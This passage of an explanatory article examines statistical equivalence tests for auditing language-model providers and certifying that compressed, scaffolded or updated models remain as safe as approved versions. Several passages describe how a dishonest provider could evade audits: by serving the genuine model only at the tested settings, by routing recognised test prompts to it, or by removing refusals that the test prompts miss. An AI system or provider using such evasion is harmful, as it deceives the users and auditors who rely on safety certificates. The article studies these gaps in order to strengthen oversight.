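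Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of the accepted set for this model. Even without those runs, the remaining implementations varied so much that the average score could not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 tokens. It could when the provider and the auditor used the same hardware and software. They say the user must decide which implementations are acceptable. That decision is a choice of margin, and here the researchers made it after seeing the scores, which an auditor who issues certificates should not do.

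They also suggest a simpler remedy, which is to alter the reference by an amount the user would tolerate and use the resulting score as the limit. In November 2025 they scored five providers of Llama 3.1 8B against such limits, using 2,000 prompts at temperature zero. Groq scored between the 16-bit reference and a copy that stored its intermediate results in 8 bits. SiliconFlow scored close to an 8-bit model, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their difference from the reference.

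Of these audits' results, Groq's comes closest to positive evidence of a match. To certify a match, an auditor would have to set the margin beforehand at the 8-bit copy's score and show that a 95% upper limit on Groq's score is below it. The calculation would have to treat the 2,000 prompts as the independent observations, since tokens within a reply depend on each other. The certificate would cover only temperature zero, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could serve the proper model only at that setting.

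A provider's results can differ between audits. Groq's Llama-3.1 8B failed in 2024 while DeepInfra's passed, but in 2025 Groq's was close to the reference and DeepInfra's was not. The audits used different methods, so this does not prove that either service changed. Even so, a result from one year should not be assumed to hold in the other.

An equivalence test against several reference deployments also needs a correction to α, unlike the composite equality test, which flags a provider only when every comparison rejects. The equivalence test would certify a provider that is within the margin of *any* accepted deployment, so each extra deployment gives a bad provider another chance to pass by luck. With ten accepted deployments, running each comparison at 0.5% is a simple way to keep the overall error at 5%.

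An auditor of a closed model does not have its weights, so the reference outputs must come from another service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares resellers with the developer's own endpoint. Its test prompts a model 250 times to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, which costs less than five cents. The test detected most cases in which one of 16 models had been completely replaced by another. It could also reject a service that had changed only the model's configuration, and a rejection alone does not show whether the model or the configuration changed. A provider that recognises the questions can evade the test by routing them to the genuine model.

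### What a flag means for safety

The prompts in these audits were encyclopaedia extracts, coding problems, everyday instructions, a single letter or a choice of colours, and none were chosen to elicit harmful replies. A provider could remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and an audit would detect this only if the change also affected the model's answers to prompts like these. Fine-tuning often has such side effects, as the earlier experiments found, but a hidden instruction that applies only to certain topics might not.

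The audited endpoint may also differ from the product that people use. Three times in 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Two of these incidents were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. An auditor who tested only the developer's API could have missed the changes.

A flag is still useful to anyone who relies on an earlier safety evaluation. That evaluation applies to the service's output distribution at the time, and a flag is evidence that the distribution has since changed. The Parasail flag would have justified repeating the evaluation, even though a broken machine caused it. The repeated evaluation has to count harmful replies to relevant prompts.

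## Equivalence tests on benchmark scores, and equivalence claims made without them

When an auditor repeats a safety evaluation, the new score rarely matches the old one exactly, so someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Equivalence tests suit this decision because a score is a single number, and a margin δ on it, such as two percentage points, is easy to interpret. A few researchers already run such tests on language models, but many developers announce that two models are equivalent without running one.

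### How many items a comparison needs

Both models usually answer the same benchmark items, which makes the comparison *paired*. Each item has the value +1 if only the new model gets it right, −1 if only the old model does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the change in score. The *discordance rate* p_d is the share of items that only one model gets right. If the two models score about the same, the variance of a single item's value is about p_d, so the standard error of the change in score over n items is about √(p_d/n).

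Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, turns this into a planning formula for the two one-sided tests:

n = ((z₁₋α + z₁₋β)·√p_d / δ)²

For α = 5% and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. Singh's main example compares two 4-bit versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B, one compressed with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, on 1,000 maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Averaged over five runs, the GPTQ version was right and the AWQ version wrong on 9.12% of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.54%. The scores differ by 0.58 points, and p_d is the sum of the two percentages, 17.66%. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives (2.487 × 0.420/0.02)², or 2,730 items.

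Singh presents 2,730 items as the number needed for 80% power when the true difference is zero. But equivalence requires both one-sided tests to reject, as *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* sets out. With 2,730 items, each test fails to reject 20% of the time, one when the estimate is too high and the other when it is too low. An estimate can't be both, so the procedure fails 40% of the time and has 60% power. For 80% power, each test may fail only 10% of the time, which raises the second z value to 1.282 and the requirement to about 3,780 items. Detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% power takes fewer items, about 3,470, so Singh is also wrong that detecting a difference takes more items than certifying equivalence.

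The original formula is correct for a non-inferiority test, which guards only against a fall in the score. This table applies both versions to the median discordance rates that Singh found between compressed models and their originals, with a margin of 2 points:

| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items to exclude a fall | Items to exclude a change either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
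| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |

GPQA is the hardest of the three benchmarks for people, but it requires the fewest items. The number of items required depends on how often the two models' results differ, which has little to do with how difficult the questions are.

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items, so the GPTQ and AWQ comparison would need about 10,900 for a non-inferiority margin of 1 point. The test also needs more items if the new model is truly worse, because the true difference is then closer to the margin. With a 2-point margin, if the new model is 0.58 points worse, the δ in the formula becomes 2 − 0.58, and the number of items rises from 2,730 to about 5,400. If it is 1 point worse, the number rises to about 10,900.

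The same formula applies to safety if "right" is replaced with "safe". Suppose two versions each give harmful replies to 1% of prompts. If they fail independently, p_d is about 2%, and a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1 point needs about 1,220 prompts, the same number per model as with separate prompts. If half of each version's failures are on prompts where the other version also fails, p_d is 1% and the test needs about 620. Pairing therefore helps only as far as the versions fail on the same prompts. Random sampling of replies limits this benefit, because a model that answers a prompt harmfully half the time will disagree with a copy of itself on half of the trials.

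### Equal scores can hide different failures

Singh collected published item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate (the share of items that only one of the two models got right) was 12%, about five times the median change in score, which was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two scores were exactly equal, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

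In the most extreme case, both versions scored 42.9% on 198 geography questions, but compression had made 34 correct answers wrong and 34 wrong answers correct. A test for a difference in score gives a p-value of 1, although the results on a third of the questions had changed.

A similar case for a safety benchmark would be an approved version that insults users on 1% of prompts and an update that helps with weapons on 1%. Their harmful rates are equal, so an equivalence test with enough data would certify the update. One remedy is to weight the harms, as in the kernels described earlier. Another is to limit the discordance rate, the share of prompts on which the verdicts on the two models differ. If this rate is at most d, then on any topic that makes up a share g of prompts, the models' harmful rates differ by at most d/g. If no verdict changes on 2,995 independent prompts, d is below 0.1%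 with 95% confidence, and the harmful rates on a topic that makes up 5% of prompts then differ by at most 2 percentage points. Few updates could meet this standard, since compression alone produces a median discordance rate of 12%.

Most of the public comparisons were also too small to support a conclusion about the score. Among 1,398 comparisons involving models from around 2023, Singh certified 4.9% as equivalent within 2 points and found a significant difference in 26.5%. For 69.2%, the data supported neither conclusion. The inconclusive share was 77.7% among 309 comparisons published by Neural Magic, now part of Red Hat, even though its compression methods changed fewer answers. People chose which comparisons to publish, so these results don't show how compression behaves in general.

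### A safety study with a margin of 2 points

Developers often wrap a model in a *scaffold*, software that calls the model several times to complete one task. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores, and registered a margin of ±2 points before collecting data. The study scored 60,112 answers from six models on four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests.

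The ReAct scaffold, which lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, lowered the overall share of safe answers by 0.8 points (90% interval −1.2 to −0.3). A multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the draft answer, also lowered it by 0.8 points (−1.4 to −0.3). Both results are significantly different from zero and also equivalent to it within 2 points. The same was true of some puzzle scores in *NOLLI*, which used a wider margin. A map-reduce scaffold, which splits the task into parts and combines the answers, lowered the share by 7.3 points, far outside the 2-point margin.

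However, the two certificates cover only an average over six models and four benchmarks. With the multi-agent scaffold, GPT-5.2's overall score fell by 3.9 points while Llama 4's rose by 3.8. The effect also varied by benchmark. The scaffold raised the truthfulness score by 4.1 points and the sycophancy score by 2.1, and its effect on refusals was within 2 points. The overall score still fell by 0.8 points, so the score on BBQ, the bias benchmark, must have fallen by about 7 points or more. That doesn't necessarily mean the answers were more biased, because BBQ also marks "unknown" as wrong when the text gives the answer, but a developer who relied on the overall certificate would miss the change.

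When Gringras compared each scaffold with direct use on each benchmark, only four of the twelve comparisons showed equivalence within 2 points. All twelve averaged scores across models, which can hide opposite changes. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by 0.4 points because a fall of 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 offset a rise of 18.8 for Llama 4. The data did not support equivalence in that case, but a test with enough prompts could have certified the average as equivalent even though both models' scores changed by far more than 2 points. A developer should test the model and scaffold it plans to deploy and require a pass on every benchmark, though this somewhat reduces the test's power.

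Gringras, the study's sole author, built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the tested models. With Opus excluded, the two small effects are no longer significant, but the map-reduce result remains.

### A study with a margin of 3 points

Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a smaller draft model propose tokens for the main model to check. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) investigated whether a poorly aligned draft model could make the main model's replies less safe. The core study used 16,783 paired samples from three pairs of models, with an equivalence margin of ±3 points on each task. Twenty-five of the 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The other two were capability tests on which both versions had the same ceiling score, where the usual formula for the interval fails.

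The number of samples overstates the evidence, because the samples come from repeated runs of only 953 prompts with different models and settings. The truthfulness task has 50 prompts. As in the earlier example of the 50 refusals, a 3-point fall could leave all 50 verdicts unchanged 22% of the time, so a valid test at the 5% level can't rule out such a fall, whatever the results. A pass on that task must depend on a normal approximation or on counting repeated prompts as new evidence. The 100 prompts that test refusals of harmful requests are barely enough to rule out a 3-point fall, and only if no verdict changes.

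Kadadekar's data support a margin much tighter than 3 points across the whole set of prompts, but they don't support a 3-point margin on the smallest task. With one of the two checking rules, the verdict changed on only two to four of the 953 prompts for each pair of models. Even four changes give a 95% upper limit of just under 1% on the share of verdicts that change. Kadadekar reports a minimum detectable difference of 7.4 to 8.3 points for each pair of models, which seems incompatible with certifying a 3-point margin, but that calculation probably ignores the pairing of results by prompt.

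The study's most convincing evidence doesn't depend on a margin. Kadadekar trained a draft model to prefer harmful replies, then compared the main model's outputs using this draft with its outputs using the normal one. All 4,006 were identical, character for character. At temperature zero with strict checking, the main model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen itself, so the draft affects speed but not content, apart from rounding errors. This argument also covers untested prompts, but extending it to a looser checking rule or a higher temperature would require further work.

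Kadadekar also ran a 70-billion-parameter model with speculative decoding. The model refused 83.9% of harmful requests, close to the rate for the smaller Llama models. The study makes no equivalence claim for this model because it was not also run without speculative decoding as a matched reference.

### Margins for rare and severe harms

A margin of 2 or 3 points can be reasonable when failures are common. In one of Kadadekar's Llama pairs, for example, the model failed to refuse 21% of the harmful requests. But if an approved model gives weapon instructions in response to 0.1% of prompts, an update could do so for almost 2.1%, almost 21 times as often, and still count as equivalent under a 2-point margin.

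Passing such a test takes very little evidence. If no verdict changes on 149 prompts, the Clopper–Pearson limit excludes a rise of 2 points. The approved model has an 86% chance of giving no harmful replies to those 149 prompts, so a developer could easily certify an update without seeing a harmful reply from either version.

A small fall in a score can also mean many more unsafe answers. Gringras calculates that the 0.8-point fall with ReAct means one extra unsafe answer for every 133 queries, and calls the effect practically negligible. A service that handles a million such queries a day would give about 7,500 more unsafe answers daily. That might be tolerable if they were wrong replies to trivia questions, but not if they were instructions for poisoning someone.

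Drug trials offer a way to rule out margins that are too wide. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, an article on registering new drugs, the margin should at least be smaller than the lower 95% confidence limit on the benefit of the standard treatment over a placebo. Otherwise a new drug could be no better than a placebo and still pass.

For a language model, the placebo could be the same model without its safety training. Suppose the model gives harmful replies to 3% of ordinary requests without that training and 1% in the approved version, and the data show that the training lowers the rate by at least 1.5 percentage points. An update with no safety training would pass a test with a margin of 2 points. The margin has to be below 1.5 points, and much smaller if the developer wants to preserve most of the benefit.

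A specification can also limit the ratio between two rates of harmful replies, as the AILuminate grades do. If the approved version's rate is 0.1%, a limit of 1.5 times that rate is a margin of 0.05 percentage points. A non-inferiority test of two equally safe versions then needs about 49,000 prompts if their failures are independent, or about 25,000 if half of each version's failures are on prompts where the other also fails. Counting harmful replies against a fixed limit would usually take fewer prompts, as explained earlier.

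### Reporting a limit instead of a verdict

Some readers may need a stricter margin than the one a study chose, and the study can help them by reporting the tightest margin its data support, which is the confidence limit furthest from zero. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this for its main result. The experiment asked language models whether anything had changed in their internal computation, sometimes after a real change and sometimes after none. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that an answer after a real change signals "changed" more strongly than an answer after no change, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. Over 11,216 paired trials the models scored about 50.07%, and an equivalence test put their advantage over guessing below 0.15 percentage points.

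Anyone whose own margin is 0.15 points or more can use this result directly. The limit comes from the data, which is legitimate because the procedure for calculating it doesn't change with the results. But calling the models "equivalent to guessing" because the result is within 0.15 points would require a reason, independent of the data, to treat 0.15 points as negligible.

The limit is tight largely because the models gave nearly the same answers whether or not anything had changed. For yes-or-no answers, the standard error of the AUROC is ½√(p_d/n), by the same reasoning as before. With 11,216 pairs and the 17.66% discordance of the GSM8K example, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, which is more than the reported limit. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same answer in every usable trial, so its AUROC was exactly 50%. But its stated confidence changed, and distinguished altered from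 unaltered runs with an AUROC of 64.7%. An equivalence result for one score therefore doesn't carry over to another, even when both come from the same reply.

One of the equivalence criteria in Kadadekar's study depends on the study's own results. Besides the 3-point margin, the study requires Cohen's h, an effect size that compares two rates on a transformed scale, to stay below 0.1. Kadadekar chose this cut-off after finding that the largest value among the matched refusal comparisons was 0.024, and acknowledges that this is circular. The cut-off has one advantage for rare harms, which is that it tightens near zero. From a baseline of 1%, it allows a rise to about 2.2%, whereas the 3-point margin allows almost 4%. But the study applies the cut-off to the estimated effect rather than to a confidence limit, so it doesn't control the risk of passing an unsafe model.

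### Published claims that state no margin

Developers of compressed models often describe the loss of quality as "negligible" or say that the model "matches" the original. Singh collected 17 such claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, then excluded one because the recorded quotation didn't appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 sources had stated a numerical margin in advance. Ten made the claim in words alone, and six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model retained. The closest thing to a margin was one vendor's remark that users "might have different tolerances on accuracy impact".

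None of the 16 sources released item-by-item results for the tasks its claim was about, though three released them for other tasks. Without these results, an outsider can't calculate the discordance rate or run the paired test. Singh couldn't assess the sample size behind five of the claims. For two of these, in the paper on the LLM.int8() method and a Meta blog post, the main evidence was a chart with no numbers that a reader could extract.

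For the other 11 evaluations, Singh estimated the discordance rate from similar comparisons among the 1,707 and calculated how many items a test with a 2-point margin would need. Ten were large enough. The eleventh, in the paper that introduced GPTQ, used 1,838 items, but the formula required 2,010. Singh considers this borderline because a lower but plausible discordance rate would reduce the requirement to 1,364. But with the correction for two tests, even the lower requirement rises to about 1,890, so the evaluation is too small across the middle half of the plausible rates. The other ten are still large enough.

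Most of these developers therefore already had enough data to run an equivalence test. Their models might have failed it, but Singh doesn't call any of the claims false.

An earlier version of the audit used the largest score change each source reported as that source's margin, which put four or five claims below the required sample size instead of one. Singh later withdrew the calculation on the grounds that a measured change is not a tolerance. Under that method, a source that reported a change of 0.1 points would need 400 times as many items as it would with a margin of 2 points, so the sources with the smallest changes would need the most items.

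Singh proposes that anyone claiming equivalence should declare a margin, run the paired test, report the discordance rate beside the change in score, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for each item. Developers may have good reason not to publish replies to dangerous prompts, but they could still publish an anonymous identifier and a safe-or-unsafe verdict for each prompt, which is all the paired test needs.

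The paper is a single-author preprint about accuracy, not safety. Singh used separate language-model sessions to extract the details of each claim and resolved discrepancies between their outputs alone. The 16 sources are too few and too narrowly chosen to show how common such claims are.

### A certificate covers one version of a model

Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use a small sample of text, called calibration data, to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh tested how much this sample matters by compressing four models with both methods, using five random draws from the same collection of text. Both methods received the same sample in each draw. Singh then compared the results on MMLU and GSM8K, for eight combinations of model and benchmark.

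In five of the eight, the better method depended on the draw. The table shows GPTQ's score minus AWQ's, in percentage points, for three of these combinations:

| Model and benchmark | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.6 | −2.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | −1.6 | −2.7 | −4.7 | +1.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 | −1.4 | +1.2 | −2.8 | −0.3 |

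Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 problems. In the first row, the standard error of each difference is about 1.3 points, so some of the reversal could come from the choice of problems. The MMLU results are stronger because they use 14,042 questions. If the two versions disagree on a fifth of these, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and a swing from −4.7 to +1.8 is far too large to come from the choice of questions.

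A developer who certifies one compressed copy therefore hasn't certified the method that made it. Compressing the same model again with a different draw can shift the score by more than the margin, so each new copy needs its own test. If the developer makes five copies and keeps the one that scores best, the final test has to use new items, because that copy's score on the original items is partly luck. To certify the method, the developer would have to test many draws and treat each draw, not each item, as an observation.

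### When the scoring changes more than the model

A 2-point margin also makes sense only if both evaluations score answers the same way. In one of Singh's experiments, changing the rule that extracts the final answer from a reply raised a model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the replies were identical. If a developer had updated the model and the extraction rule together, an equivalence test would have counted the whole 33-point gap as a change in the model.

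The form of the question has a similar effect. Gringras gave five models the same items with and without a list of possible answers. Without the list, the share of safe answers rose by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 points on sycophancy. An automatic rule scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences may come partly from the change in scoring method. The map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts, so some of its 7.3-point fall may reflect a change in the test rather than a less safe model.

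Both models can also pass under a scoring rule that misses the harm. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, study models that can call software tools, for example to filter job applications. They cite evidence that such a model can refuse a request in words and still propose the prohibited action in the same reply. Two versions might have equal refusal rates while one proposes many more harmful actions. Bonás and colleagues therefore count a reply as a violation if it contains a harmful tool call, regardless of the accompanying text. When their judge returns no valid verdict, they leave the reply unlabelled instead of counting it as safe.

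Their test set also shows how few independent observations a large evaluation can contain. Its 800 replies per condition come from 40 scenarios, each written in five languages, with four replies to each version. Bonás and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole groups of related scenarios, keeping translations and repeated replies together. In the worst case, the 20 replies to each scenario would all be safe or all be unsafe. Even if an update changed none of the 800 verdicts, a developer could then rule out only a rise of about 7 percentage points or more in the violation rate.
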